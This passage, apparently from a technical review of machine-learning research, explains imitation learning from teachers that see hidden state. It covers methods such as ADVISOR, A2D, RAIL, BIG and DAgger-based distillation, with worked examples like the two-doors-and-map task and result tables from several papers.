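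Here λ is a threshold, usually 1, and is unrelated to the λ in MAMBA. The rule makes sense only when Q is positive. Suppose λ is 1, the learner's own action has a Q of 5 and an uncertainty of 0.5, and the suggestion has a Q of 4 and an uncertainty of 7. The optimistic values are 5.5 and 11, so the learner tries the suggestion. If experience then reduces the suggestion's uncertainty to 1 without changing its Q, its optimistic value falls to 5 and the learner returns to its own action. The Q-filter also compares the two actions, but doesn't account for uncertainty.

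In the simulated Ant task, a four-legged robot often learns to stand still, for a score of about 1,000, before it learns to walk. With an oracle that scored 2,100, CCGE learned to walk in about 15% of the training steps that the same learning algorithm needed without an oracle. With an oracle stuck in a poor routine, CCGE learned slightly more slowly than with no oracle, because it kept returning to bad advice when uncertain.

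If CCGE's uncertainty estimates are wrong, the learner may never try a good suggestion because the estimate for it is too low, or may keep trying a bad one because the estimate stays too high. One version of CCGE measures uncertainty by how much two networks disagree about Q, so the estimate is low when both networks make the same mistake. In the experiments, switching to another uncertainty estimate made much less difference than switching to another oracle, but both estimates were reasonable.

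### Advice that is right only for the oracle

Even an expert's advice can be bad for a learner that cannot follow it through. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) tested this with language models in *When to Follow the Teacher*. They took 512 answers to mathematics problems from a model with 1.7 billion parameters and found the point in each where it disagreed most with a stronger model. They replaced the token there with the stronger model's preferred token and let the small model finish. This turned wrong answers right in 9.6% of cases and right answers wrong in 9.8%.

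For example, suppose a learner solves a problem 60% of the time with a simple method and 20% of the time with an advanced one, while the oracle solves it 90% of the time with the advanced method. If the learner uses the simple method nine times in ten and the advanced one otherwise, its overall success rate is 56%. Always using the advanced method would lower that rate to 20% until the learner learns to carry out that method's later steps.

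Sabbaghi and colleagues therefore weight each of the oracle's suggestions by its advantage under the learner's policy, not the oracle's. Their method, AOPD, estimates the effect of these weights from the learner's attempts. After a successful attempt, it reinforces the tokens the learner chose, especially those the oracle also favours. After a failure, it discourages the learner's tokens and promotes the oracle's alternatives.

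The table shows the success rates of the small model on a single attempt. "Copying" means on-policy distillation.

| Training | Open-Thoughts | AIME 2024 | AMC | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.6% | 14.7% | 40.1% | 5.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.8% | 22.3% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| Copying | 73.2% | 32.1% | 61.8% | 16.0% |
| Copying and reinforcement learning | 72.8% | 25.0% | 55.8% | 12.1% |
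| AOPD | 78.4% | 35.0% | 65.1% | 15.8% |

Adding a reward to copying did not help here, and Sabbaghi and colleagues show why it can fail. The reward favours successful answers, but the copying term still pulls the learner towards actions it cannot follow through on. For any fixed weight on copying, they construct a two-step task in which a small update lowers the learner's success rate, even though the oracle outperforms it. With AOPD, a sufficiently small exact update never lowers the expected reward, so a learner that already matches the oracle can go on to surpass it.

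### Copying a person who has AI assistants

The methods above that surpass a single oracle rely on a reward. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a way to exceed unaided human skill by imitation alone. The learner copies a person who works with AI assistants, then becomes an assistant for later demonstrations. If the person performs better with this help, the next learner has better demonstrations to copy. The process can also run continuously, with the person always using the latest version of the learner.

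In chess, the assistants might evaluate moves or point out important features of a position. The person would have to demonstrate these tasks, as well as choosing moves, so that the assistants could learn them. Christiano prefers imitation partly because a learner that fails to copy a person properly is unlikely to pursue a hostile goal. He also suspects that training on rewards from the environment will be hard to control as AI systems become more capable.

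The main difficulty is ensuring that the person contributes enough to justify involving them. Suppose a chess player asks an assistant to rate the position after every possible move and always plays the highest-rated one. The player is then doing one-step policy improvement by hand, which a program could do far more efficiently. Christiano acknowledges that in some fields his proposal would be standard reinforcement learning with an unnecessary person added. The person has to add judgement that this procedure lacks.

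Imperfect copying can also stop progress. Christiano notes that AI systems can imitate people perfectly in very few fields, so the demonstrator may have to work in a way that the learner can copy. If assistance adds 100 points to a player's chess rating and copying loses 40, the rating rises by 60 points each round. Once copying loses at least as many points as assistance adds, further rounds bring no improvement.

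## When the oracle sees what the learner cannot

An oracle that makes no mistakes can still be a poor model to copy if it acts on facts that the learner can't observe, as the porter with the radio did in the delivery robot example. Researchers often build such teachers on purpose, because a program that reads exact positions from a simulator learns faster than one that works from camera images. People can be such teachers too. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that learns fruit picking from people, who judge ripeness partly by touch. A robot without a sense of touch should inspect a doubtful fruit from all sides, but people never demonstrate this because they don't need to do it.

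A task is partially observable if the learner's observations leave part of the state unknown. The learner can keep a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given everything it has observed. Some actions are worth taking only because they improve this belief, and a teacher that already sees the state has no reason to take them.

### Two doors and a map

Suppose a reward of 1 is behind one of two doors, with equal probability. A map shows which door, but reading it reduces the return by 0.1. The teacher already knows which door is correct, so it never reads the map and gets a return of 1. The learner doesn't know, so its best policy is to read the map and open the door it shows, for a return of 0.9. If the learner instead copies the teacher, it sees the same room in every demonstration, with the teacher opening the left door half the time and the right door the other half.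 It therefore guesses without reading the map and gets an average return of 0.5.

The copy's regret relative to the teacher is 0.5. Only 0.1 of this is unavoidable, because the learner has to give up that much reward to get the map. The other 0.4 comes from copying the teacher.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove the general result. If the learner can adopt any policy based on its observations, the policy with the smallest log loss is

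π_copy(a | o) = Σ P(s | o) · π_teacher(a | s)

Here o is everything the learner has observed, and the sum runs over all states s. P(s | o) is the share of training cases with observation o in which the true state is s. The best copy therefore averages the teacher's actions over what the learner cannot see.

The proof compares training cases that look the same to the learner, so the learner must use the same action probabilities in all of them. In the example, the average log loss is −0.5 log π(left) − 0.5 log π(right), which is smallest when both probabilities are 1/2. Giving any probability to reading the map would leave less for the doors and increase the loss. The teacher never reads the map in either state, so its average probability of doing so is zero, however likely each state is.

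If the teacher acts the same way in all states that look alike to the learner, the average of its actions over those states is the teacher's own policy, and the learner loses nothing by copying it. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) gives a condition under which copying still works. A language model has a related problem when its teacher is a copy of itself that has seen the solution.

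### The lighthouse

Weihs and colleagues illustrate the formula with a gridworld called 1D-Lighthouse. The learner starts in the middle of a row of squares and can see only a short distance. The goal is at the left or right end, with equal probability. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. Until the learner has seen an end, the teacher's advice is "left" in half the cases and "right" in the other half, if training covers all situations equally. A learner that copies this advice therefore moves at random until an end comes into view.

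With ten squares on each side and a view of one square, the teacher needs 10 steps. The best learner walks toward one end and turns back if it sees that the goal is not there. This takes 10 or 28 steps, an average of 19. The copy has to wander nine squares from its start before it sees an end, which takes 9² = 81 steps on average. Reaching the goal takes another 10 on average, for a total of 91.

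In a two-dimensional version, Weihs and colleagues varied how far the teacher and the learner could see. Learners came close to the best possible result when both saw equally far. They did much worse when the teacher saw even slightly farther, although the largest gaps did not always produce the worst results.

A learner that copies the oracle can also take dangerous risks. *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* (Warrington, Lavington and colleagues, 2020) includes a gridworld called Frozen Lake, where the agent loses 2 points for each move, gains 20 for reaching the goal and loses 100 for hitting a patch of weak ice. The oracle knows where the weak ice is and crosses the lake safely. The learner copies it and crosses too, but should walk around the lake because it doesn't know where the ice is weak. In the paper's Tiger Door task, pressing a button reveals where the hazard is. The oracle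 already knows this and never presses the button, so the learner can't learn to press it by copying.

Poisoned Doors, a task from Weihs and colleagues, has four doors. One is locked with a fixed ten-symbol code and hides a reward of 1. The other three are unlocked. One of these, chosen at random each episode, hides a reward of 2, and the other two each give a reward of -2. The teacher always opens the door with the reward of 2, but the learner can't see which door that is, so a learner that imitates the teacher picks one of the three unlocked doors at random.

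| Task | Teacher's return | Best return for the learner | Copy's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two doors and a map | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Frozen Lake | 10.66 | 4 | −26.6 |
| Tiger Door | 6 | 2 | −54 |
| Poisoned Doors | 2 | 1 | −0.67 |

### Why more data and more questions do not help

More demonstrations help the learner estimate the average more accurately, but the average is the wrong thing to learn. Even a million demonstrations of the two doors would include no example of reading the map.

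DAgger, which asks the teacher what to do in the situations the learner reaches, doesn't solve this either. At the start, the teacher still names a door. Its advice would be useful after the learner had read the map, because the learner could then tell the two cases apart, but the teacher never advises it to read the map. Warrington and colleagues show that repeatedly copying the teacher on the learner's own states also leads to an averaged policy, if the learner can represent that policy and each update is exact.

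*RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) measured this on several simulated tasks. In Corners, the learner starts at the centre of a 9 × 9 grid and has 60 steps to find a target in one of the four corners. Only the teacher sees which corner it is, but the learner could visit all four corners in 28 steps. In TunnelVision, the teacher sees all the neighbouring squares, while the learner sees only the three in front of it and has to turn to see the others. CollectHealth has more complex observations. The table shows how often the trained learners succeeded.

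| Training method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24% | 12% | 28% |
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% |
| Reward plus a term for agreeing with the teacher (COSIL) | 28% | 0% | 8% |
| Reward alone | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| Teacher penalised for actions that are hard to copy (SITT) | 37% | 74% | 49% |
| Teacher limited to shared information (RAIL) | 100% | 100% | 98% |

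Cloning succeeded in Corners about as often as picking one corner at random would. Querying the teacher with DAgger helped a lot in CollectHealth, where the learner's drift into unfamiliar states caused much of the trouble, but it helped very little in TunnelVision. Mammadov and colleagues then repeated the training with learners that received the same information as the teacher. All the earlier methods matched or approached the teacher's performance, so the missing information was the main cause of the failures.

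### Imitating only where the teacher can be copied

One repair is to use the teacher's advice where the learner can follow it and rewards elsewhere. ADVISOR (Adaptive Insubordination), by Weihs and colleagues, sets the balance separately for each state:

loss(s) = w(s) × imitation loss + (1 − w(s)) × reward loss

w(s) = exp(−α · D(s))

To calculate D, ADVISOR trains an auxiliary policy on the learner's observations by imitation alone. D(s) is the KL divergence between the teacher's and the auxiliary policy's action probabilities in state s, and α sets how quickly the weight falls as D(s) grows.

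In the example with two doors, the auxiliary policy initially gives each door a probability of 1/2, while the teacher gives one door a probability of 1. D is therefore log 2, or about 0.69. If α is 4, the weight on imitation is 1/16, so the learner trains almost entirely on reward and can discover that reading the map increases its reward. Once the learner has read the map, the auxiliary policy can predict the teacher's choice exactly. D falls to zero, the weight rises to 1, and the learner copies the teacher.

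This differs from imitating first and practising afterwards. In Poisoned Doors, early imitation teaches the learner to open unlocked doors. It then has to unlearn this and find one code among 59,049 by chance. The best imitation method scored −0.59, reward alone scored 0, the best standard combination scored −0.17, and ADVISOR scored 1, the best possible return. The ADVISOR learner probably got the code from the teacher's answers after choosing the locked door, since learners trained on reward alone never found it.

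ADVISOR also helped on tasks that were not built to show the problem. In one, a simulated robot had to reach given coordinates inside a home, and it succeeded 88.2% of the time with ADVISOR, 79.0% with reward alone and 76.7% with imitation alone. When the robot had to find an object of a given type, ADVISOR led after a tenth of the training, with 22.7% success compared with 11.1% for reward alone. By the end, reward alone was slightly ahead, at 31.6% to 29.9%.

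The method needs a reward and, in its standard form, a teacher that can answer in any state the learner reaches. The learner also has to find the information-gathering actions by trial and error, which can be slow if they are rare or if their benefit comes much later. The reward part of the training can also use hidden facts by giving them to the critic but not the policy, as in *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025).

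COSIL combines reward and imitation without making this distinction. In all three of Mammadov and colleagues' tasks, its learner did much worse than one trained on reward alone, because the imitation term kept rewarding actions that made sense only for the teacher.

### Changing the teacher

Another approach is to retrain the teacher so that its behaviour is worth copying. Warrington and colleagues' method, A2D (Adaptive Asymmetric DAgger), repeats three steps:

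1. The learner acts, sometimes with the teacher taking some of the actions early in training.
2. A reinforcement learning update changes the teacher to increase the learner's return.
3. The learner trains to imitate the changed teacher.

The second step scores the teacher's actions by their value to the learner. If the prize is behind the left door, opening that door is worth 1 to the teacher but only 0.5 to the learner, which doesn't know where the prize is. Reading the map is worth 0.9 to the learner, which can use it. The update therefore pushes the teacher towards reading a map it doesn't need, and the learner copies that behaviour.

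With exact updates and flexible enough policies, A2D converges to the best policy for the learner. In practice, it estimates values from individual episodes, which can bias the updates. Warrington and colleagues report that this bias is usually small. In Frozen Lake and Tiger Door, A2D reliably reached the best return for the learner and needed about as much practice as a reinforcement learner that could see the full state.

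Another test of A2D used a driving simulator in which a child ran out from behind a parked truck in half of the trials. The teacher's input included whether a child was there, and it slowed down only if one was. A learner that copied it approached the truck at speed and braked only when the child appeared, too late to stop reliably. A2D learned more slowly than plain copying, but it achieved a higher return and avoided collisions.

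A2D requires a reward, access to the hidden state during training and a teacher that training can change. The last requirement rules out human teachers and the fixed route-finding programs that Weihs and colleagues used.

From the start, RAIL (Representation-Aligned Imitation Learning) prevents the teacher from using hidden facts. One network converts the teacher's observations into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the learner's. Training makes the two lists similar when they describe the same moment and different otherwise, so they mostly keep information that both the teacher and the learner have. The teacher uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that takes only its list as input, and the learner then uses the same policy with its own list.

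The reward must not influence the networks that produce these lists. When Mammadov and colleagues allowed this, the teachers still succeeded at least 93% of the time, but the learners' success rates fell to 28% in Corners, 18% in TunnelVision and 71% in CollectHealth. In the normal version, a network predicting the target corner from the teacher's list was right 25.4% of the time, about the same as guessing.

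RAIL needs a reward and paired observations of the same moments. It has no formal guarantee that the learner can reproduce the teacher's policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning also solved Corners and TunnelVision every time, so RAIL's advantage over it appears only in the tasks with more complex observations.

A designer can also directly restrict what a planning program knows. *Racing the Clock* (Meher, He and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated robots to find as many objects of a given type as possible within a limited number of steps. One teacher knew where every object was. Another did not know what was in rooms it hadn't entered, but knew which types of room usually contain such objects. The fully informed teacher found more objects itself, but with 2,000 steps its learner found 65.5% of the reachable objects, compared with 72.7% for the other teacher's learner.

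Meher and colleagues point out that a route planned with full information never includes a decision made without knowing what is behind a door. The learner with the less informed teacher had the highest average at every step limit they tested, though the comparison covers only ten test homes. Such a teacher must itself search well under uncertainty, which makes it harder to build than one that plans a route between known objects.

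### Setting a price on exploration

ADVISOR, A2D and RAIL all need a reward. Vuorio and colleagues' method, BIG (Bayesian solution to the Imitation Gap), is for tasks where nobody can specify one. In their main example, one door hides gold, with a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger, with a reward of −100. The learner can listen for the tiger, with a reward of −1. If listening always reveals the tiger's door and later rewards are not discounted, opening a door at random earns −45 on average, while listening first earns 9.

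The teacher goes straight to the gold. Inverse reinforcement learning can infer from this that gold is good and the tiger is bad, but the demonstrations contain no information about the cost of listening. BIG fills this in with a prior, a probability distribution that the designer chooses in advance. It works in three stages:

1. It infers a reward function from the demonstrations, allowing for the fact that the teacher knew something the learner does not.
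2. It sets the reward for exploratory actions to k times the highest possible reward, using the designer's prior for k.
3. It uses a simulator to train a policy that maximises expected return given the learner's changing beliefs about the hidden fact.

In the tiger example, the true penalty for listening corresponds to k = −0.1. A value of k near 1 makes listening almost as attractive as the gold, so the learner keeps listening until it is nearly certain, and at k = 1 it listens forever. When k is very low, it hardly listens and risks choosing the tiger's door. The experiments, in which listening sometimes gave the wrong answer, showed this pattern. In a larger maze that the learner saw as images, it explored about as much with intermediate values of k as with a hand-written reward. Without the prior, the learner began by choosing a door at random.

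BIG therefore does not get information-gathering behaviour from the demonstrations. The designer must specify which actions are safe ways to explore and roughly how much to penalise them. The method also needs a simulator in which the hidden facts vary as they will in use. In the experiments, Vuorio and colleagues gave the learner the exact rule for updating its beliefs, which a larger system would have to learn.

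### Demonstrations as clues to a hidden context

Sometimes the hidden fact stays the same over many episodes, and the learner can work it out from rewards. *Sequential Decision Making with Expert Demonstrations under Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Balazadeh, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tutoring program. Human teachers can see each student's learning style and adapt to it, but the records of their lessons don't include it. The program then teaches one new student over many lessons.

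The ExPerior (Experts-as-Priors) method uses the demonstrations to estimate how common each hidden context is. It looks for a distribution of contexts that makes the experts' recorded choices likely, assuming that the experts usually chose well. At the start of each episode, the learner samples a context from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that context. It then updates its beliefs using the rewards it received.

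Suppose there are two doors and no map, and the prize stays behind the same door in every episode. If experts chose the left door in 90% of the demonstrations, the learner's first guess is right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they chose each door equally often, its first guess is right half the time, no better than guessing without demonstrations.

Experiments showed the same effect. In one set, the learner repeatedly chose from a fixed list of options. Balazadeh and colleagues grouped these problems by how much the best option varied between contexts. ExPerior's total regret was 0.7 when it varied little, 6.8 when it varied moderately and 24.5 when it varied a lot. A learner that knew the true distribution of contexts did about equally well, with total regret of 0.9, 7.3 and 21.5. So ExPerior was limited by the variety of contexts, not by its estimate of how common they were.

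Those results used a prior of the right mathematical form. With a badly chosen form, regret was between about 460 and 550. A version that assumes no particular form had regrets of 11.6, 25.7 and 41.3, so it is safer when the designer doesn't know the right form.

The benefit also shrank in Deep Sea, a grid in which the learner moves down one row at a time and must reach a goal in the bottom row. With 1,000 demonstrations, ExPerior had a large advantage over a similar learner without demonstrations when the goal was always in the same column. This advantage narrowed as the possible goals spread over a quarter, half and then all of the columns, but ExPerior stayed ahead throughout.

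ExPerior needs rewards during use and enough episodes to learn from them. Balazadeh and colleagues also assume that the context stays fixed while the learner trains. If the prize moved at random before every episode, no method could do better than guessing unless it had a source of information such as the map. A changing context does less harm when one policy is safe in every context. In a version of Frozen Lake where the weak ice moved every episode, the general version of ExPerior achieved a return of 6 with moderately competent experts, which is the best possible return for the learner. With experts that acted almost at random, its return was −22.6.

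## When copying an all-seeing teacher is good enough

A learner can safely copy a teacher that sees hidden facts if the learner can work out those facts from its own observations. For example, one camera image doesn't show how fast a robot's leg is swinging, but a few images in a row usually do. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of distillation research, draws this lesson from robotics, where many robots and driving systems have learned from teachers that see a simulator's true state.

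### Learning to act, then learning to see

The designer usually starts by training or programming a teacher that reads the true state from a simulator, such as the exact position and speed of every object. The learner then trains, often with DAgger, to match the teacher's actions using only its own sensors. Driving researchers call this "learning by cheating". In the version that *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) describes, the teacher has the precise layout of the map and plans without perception errors, and the learner reproduces its actions from sensor data.

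This takes less training than having the learner work from rewards alone. A learner that starts with images and rewards has to work out simultaneously what the images mean and which actions earn rewards. Here, the teacher first learns to act from a short list of accurate numbers, so the learner only has to learn to interpret the images, and it has a correct action to copy for each one. Song and colleagues cite earlier controlled experiments in which distillation converged faster and more steadily than reinforcement learning from the sensors.

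Learning to act can take a lot of computation even with perfect information. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) used compact descriptions of the state to train a robot arm to screw a nut onto a bolt, running about a million simulations in parallel. Training took about 128 hours and reached a 70% success rate. The researchers also distilled another arm's policies into camera-based ones, which assembled real parts without further training.

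Some systems keep a reward in the second stage. *VLA-Stem* (2026), a safety mechanism for robots, trains a teacher to avoid fixed obstacles and then moving ones. It then trains the learner on the same reward plus a penalty for departing from the teacher's action probabilities. *LUCID* (2026), which trains robots in dexterous skills, reduces the weight on matching the teacher from 1.0 to 0.1 over the first 1,000 rounds of training. It applies the same weight in every state, unlike ADVISOR, which sets the weight separately for each state.

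### A failure with nothing to look up

Copying can fail even when the learner cannot gather information. Cai, Liu and colleagues prove this with a single-step task in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*.

For example, suppose a robot handles parcels, a third of which are fragile and the rest sturdy. Half of the sturdy parcels carry a visible mark. The other sturdy parcels and all the fragile ones look plain. Handling a fragile parcel gently earns a reward of 1, handling a sturdy one quickly earns 0.2, and the wrong choice earns nothing. The teacher knows which parcels are fragile and always chooses correctly.

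A plain parcel is equally likely to be fragile or sturdy. The best copy averages the teacher's actions, so it handles half of the plain parcels gently and half quickly, earning an average of 0.3 on each. Handling them all gently would earn 0.5. Since two thirds of parcels look plain, copying loses 2/3 × 0.2, or about 0.13 per parcel, compared with the learner's best policy. Copying gives both mistakes equal weight, although breaking a fragile parcel is five times as bad as being slow with a sturdy one.

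In general, Cai and colleagues show that the loss can be at least

(1 − ε)(1 − γ)/4

Here ε is the smaller of the two rewards, and γ measures how informative the observations are. A task is γ-observable if, for any two beliefs b and b′ about the state,

‖P(o | b) − P(o | b′)‖ ≥ γ · ‖b − b′‖

The left side is the total difference between the observation probabilities that the two beliefs imply, and the norm on the right is the total difference between the beliefs. In the example, γ is the share of sturdy parcels with a mark, so the bound is 0.8 × 0.5/4 = 0.1. At γ = 1 every observation reveals the state and the bound is zero. The bound applies to a perfect copy, so more data can't reduce the loss. It also holds whichever policy collects the data, and for KL divergence and other common measures of mismatch.

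### When the history reveals the state

Copying works if nothing like the plain parcel can occur. Cai and colleagues call their version of this requirement the deterministic filter condition:

s_1 = ψ_1(o_1), and s_h = ψ_h(s_(h−1), a_(h−1), o_h) for every later step h

Here s is the state, a the action, o the observation and ψ a fixed function that the learner doesn't know in advance. The first observation determines the first state. After that, the previous state, the last action and the new observation together determine the new state. Equivalently, the learner's complete history always determines the current state.

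Two different kinds of environment satisfy the condition. In one, the starting state is fixed and every action has a predictable effect. The condition then holds even if the observations are useless. For example, a robot that starts at a known charging point and has wheels that never slip can keep track of its position in the dark. In the other, called a Block MDP, movement between states may be random, but each observation can come from only one state, as in a building where every room has its own number on the wall.

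The algorithm first trains a teacher on the true state with any standard method. It then runs the teacher and records which state followed each combination of previous state, action and observation. The learner uses this table to track the state and takes the action the teacher would take there. The condition allows only one next state for each combination, so recording a combination once is enough, and the learner can go wrong only on combinations missing from the table. If it meets a missing combination in a fraction ε of episodes, and each step earns at most 1, it loses at most εH.

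This method comes within ε of the teacher's return with probability at least 1 − δ, using a number of episodes and an amount of computing time polynomial in the horizon, the numbers of states, actions and observations, 1/ε and log(1/δ). Seeing the state during training can greatly reduce the number of episodes needed. Suppose the most recent k steps always reveal the state. Without access to the state in training, a learner with A actions can need a number of episodes proportional to A^k, which is more than a billion for two actions and k = 30. With access, the guarantee doesn't depend on k, and the designer doesn't need to know k.

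### When observations are nearly enough

Real cameras rarely meet such a strict condition. Song and colleagues trained networks to predict the full state of simulated walking bodies using one to five recent images. The predictions were imperfect, especially early in each episode. Joint angles were easy to predict, but limb rotation speeds were hard. Some of the error may come from the networks, so the test suggests that the images leave the state uncertain but doesn't prove it.

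To analyse this middle case, they distinguish two errors. Decodability error is the probability that the learner's best guess of the state is wrong, given everything it has observed:

E[1 − max b(s)]

Here b(s) is the learner's belief in state s, and the maximum is over all states. Belief contraction error is how much the belief changes, on average, if the learner uses only its last L observations and actions instead of its whole history.

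Distillation needs a small decodability error because the learner has to know which state the teacher is reacting to. Reinforcement learning with a short memory needs only a small belief contraction error. Suppose the learner bets on a hidden coin that someone tosses again before every bet. It can't guess the coin reliably, so its decodability error is 1/2. Remembering earlier tosses wouldn't help, so its belief contraction error is zero. Reinforcement learning can find the best bet without knowing how the coin fell, whereas distillation trains the learner to match a teacher that is right every time.

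The two errors behave differently in what Song and colleagues call a perturbed Block MDP. With probability 1 − δ, the observation identifies the state, and otherwise it can be anything, as with a sensor that occasionally fails. If there are S states, belief contraction error is at most

2√S · (8δ)^(L/2)

With 100 states and δ = 0.01, this is about 0.13 for a memory of four steps and less than 0.001 for eight. The bound holds no matter how random the environment is.

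Decodability error depends much more on that randomness. If actions have predictable effects, the learner can usually work out its later states from one clear observation, so a later sensor failure does little harm. The distilled policy's regret is then at most of order δ, plus H times the belief contraction bound, when the maximum possible return is 1. If the state changes completely at random, earlier observations give no information about the current state, and the learner cannot tell which state it is in whenever the sensor fails. With δ = 0.01, the sensor fails at least once in 63% of 100-step episodes.

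Song and colleagues prove that, in the worst case of this kind, the learner's behaviour must differ from the teacher's by an amount proportional to δH, up to the maximum possible difference, however long the learner's memory is. The bound for reinforcement learning keeps improving with a longer memory, though the computing time grows exponentially with its length L.

### Walker, dog and humanoid

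Song and colleagues tested these predictions on three simulated tasks, in which a two-legged walker had to run and a dog and a humanoid had to walk. The teachers saw the true state and trained with MrQ, a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm. The learners saw only a stack of recent camera images, usually three. One group learned from the teacher by behaviour cloning on 2,000 episodes, and another by DAgger. A third had no teacher and trained on rewards with MrQ for 50,000 episodes. The researchers ran each experiment five times and measured return against computing time, including the time to train the teacher.

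When movement was predictable, DAgger achieved the best return on all three tasks and reached it faster than reinforcement learning. Behaviour cloning was competitive on the walker but not on the dog or the humanoid.

The researchers then made movement unpredictable by adding random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, to every action on the humanoid and dog tasks. The learners saw two, three or four images. Reinforcement learning's advantage over DAgger generally grew with the noise, and reinforcement learning was better at the higher noise levels. Extra images didn't help DAgger. They sometimes helped reinforcement learning, but made it slower.

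| Setting | Better method | Effect of more images |
|---|---|---|
| No motor noise | DAgger, on all three tasks | Not compared |
| Higher motor noise | Reinforcement learning | No gain for DAgger, some gains for reinforcement learning |

These results fit the theory, but another measurement supports it less well. The researchers estimated belief contraction error by comparing networks that saw between two and five images with one that saw ten. The dog task had the largest estimated error of the three, yet reinforcement learning came closest to the best return there. The estimate relied on simplified beliefs and on episodes in which the teacher acted, so it may not accurately measure the quantity in the theorem.

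A designer with a good simulator can therefore try distillation first if actions have predictable effects, but should compare it with reinforcement learning if they don't. The experiments used artificial noise and tasks in which the learner never had to seek information, so they don't show which method to use in tasks like the example with the two doors and the map.

### Teachers that allow for noise

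The learner has to predict the teacher's action, not the state, so confusing two states that look alike does no harm if the teacher acts the same way in both. Song and colleagues therefore trained the teacher with extra motor noise, which made its actions change little between similar states.

Noise can have this effect because it discourages actions that work only when carried out exactly. Suppose a robot can step anywhere on a wide stone. A teacher with perfect control has no reason to prefer one spot, so it may step on the left edge in one state and the right edge in a very similar one. A teacher whose foot might miss its target aims for the middle in both states, which is easier to copy.

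In the experiment, teachers trained with noise levels from 0.1 to 0.5, and learners copied them with DAgger in an environment where the noise was always 0.2. Some teachers trained with more noise were easier to predict than the teacher trained at 0.2, and their learners earned higher returns than its learner did, substantially higher on the humanoid and modestly higher on the dog.

The benefit disappeared when the learner's environment had no noise. In that case, the best teacher was one trained without noise. Too much noise could also backfire in principle, if it leaves no action safe and the teacher's choices start to vary again. Song and colleagues present the idea as a proof of concept. They compare it to methods such as A2D, which repeatedly retrain the teacher to suit the learner, whereas their approach needs only one change to the teacher's training.

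### Deciding what the teacher should know

Many driving teachers are hand-written programs, which A2D can't retrain. Nguyen and colleagues instead edited the rules of one such program, PDM-Lite, which drives in the CARLA simulator. The original program reacted to pedestrians that the learner's cameras could not see, and relied on exact speeds that the learner could only estimate. The new version ignores road users outside the camera view and brakes when visible hazards are near, even if their exact speeds suggest no collision. It also drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room for oncoming traffic when it turns.

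The same learner trained on equal amounts of data from each teacher. The driving score, out of 100, combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other violations.

| Teacher | Learner's score on 2 km routes | Learner's score on 150 m routes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Restricted to what the learner can see and estimate | 34.1 | 84.9 |

The teacher's own driving score stayed the same, so the improvement didn't come from the teacher driving better. Each score is an average over three trained learners, and those trained with the original teacher varied considerably. The much larger gain on the longer routes is consistent with small mismatches adding up over a drive.

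The learner also had less information than the teacher about where to go. The teacher had a detailed route, while the learner had only one target point at a time and sometimes steered straight towards it despite obstacles. Changing how the network used this point raised the score on long routes to 40.7, and adding the previous and next points raised it to 42.1. A designer can therefore narrow the gap by restricting the teacher or giving the learner more information.

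Meher and colleagues found that the best-performing teacher does not always produce the best learner. They compared three teachers for robots that search homes for objects: the fully informed teacher, a room-level teacher that did not know what was in rooms it hadn't entered, and a greedy frontier teacher that explored to cover as much ground as possible. The table shows the average percentage of reachable objects found by each teacher and by its learner within a given number of steps.

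| Policy | 150 steps | 400 steps | 800 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informed teacher | 91.3 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Room-level teacher | 45.7 | 91.6 | 97.1 | 98.0 |
| Greedy frontier teacher | 24.4 | 52.1 | 85.8 | 93.8 |
| Learner before this training | 28.3 | 35.5 | 38.8 | 44.8 |
| Learner from fully informed teacher | 28.3 | 45.0 | 58.6 | 65.5 |
| Learner from room-level teacher | 31.6 | 58.0 | 64.5 | 72.7 |
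| Learner from greedy frontier teacher | 25.6 | 44.5 | 54.6 | 68.5 |

With 150 steps, the fully informed teacher found twice as many objects as the room-level teacher, but its learner did no better than before training. The teacher's advantage came from knowing where to go first, which the learner could not see. With 2,000 steps, even the greedy frontier teacher produced a slightly better learner than the fully informed teacher did. The 95% margins for the learners are about ±6 to 8 points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

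Meher and colleagues suggest giving a teacher what the learner can perceive or learn from data, and withholding what the learner can discover only by acting. Their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of withholding information, because the room-level teacher also planned over rooms instead of individual objects. To separate the two, they propose testing a room-level teacher that knows the contents of every room, and an object-level teacher that knows only the objects it has seen.

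Better teaching also has limits. At 800 and 2,000 steps, 92–93% of the best learner's forward moves went over ground it had already covered. Its teacher kept an explicit map of the rooms, while the learner had to remember them from video, so improving the learner's memory would probably have helped more than improving the teacher.

### Showing the hidden state only to the critic

Information hidden from the policy can also help a learner that never copies a teacher. The critic, which estimates action values, is needed only during training, so it can take the true state as input while the policy takes only sensor data. Researchers call this asymmetric actor-critic. *All-For-One* (2026) lists contact forces, friction and object positions among the facts that robotics researchers give to critics.

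This avoids the copying problem because the critic evaluates the results of the learner's own actions. It can therefore also reward actions that gather information, such as reading a map.

However, a critic given only the true state produces biased estimates. Suppose the parcel robot handles plain parcels gently and marked ones quickly, which is its best policy. The critic's input includes whether a parcel is sturdy but not whether the robot has seen a mark. Half of sturdy parcels are marked and earn 0.2, so the critic's estimate is 0.1 for a sturdy parcel and 1 for a fragile one. Averaging these gives an estimate of 0.55 for a plain parcel. The true value is 0.5, because the robot handles every plain sturdy parcel gently and earns nothing for it.

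*Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) corrects this by giving the critic both the state s and the learner's history h. The two kinds of value then agree on average:

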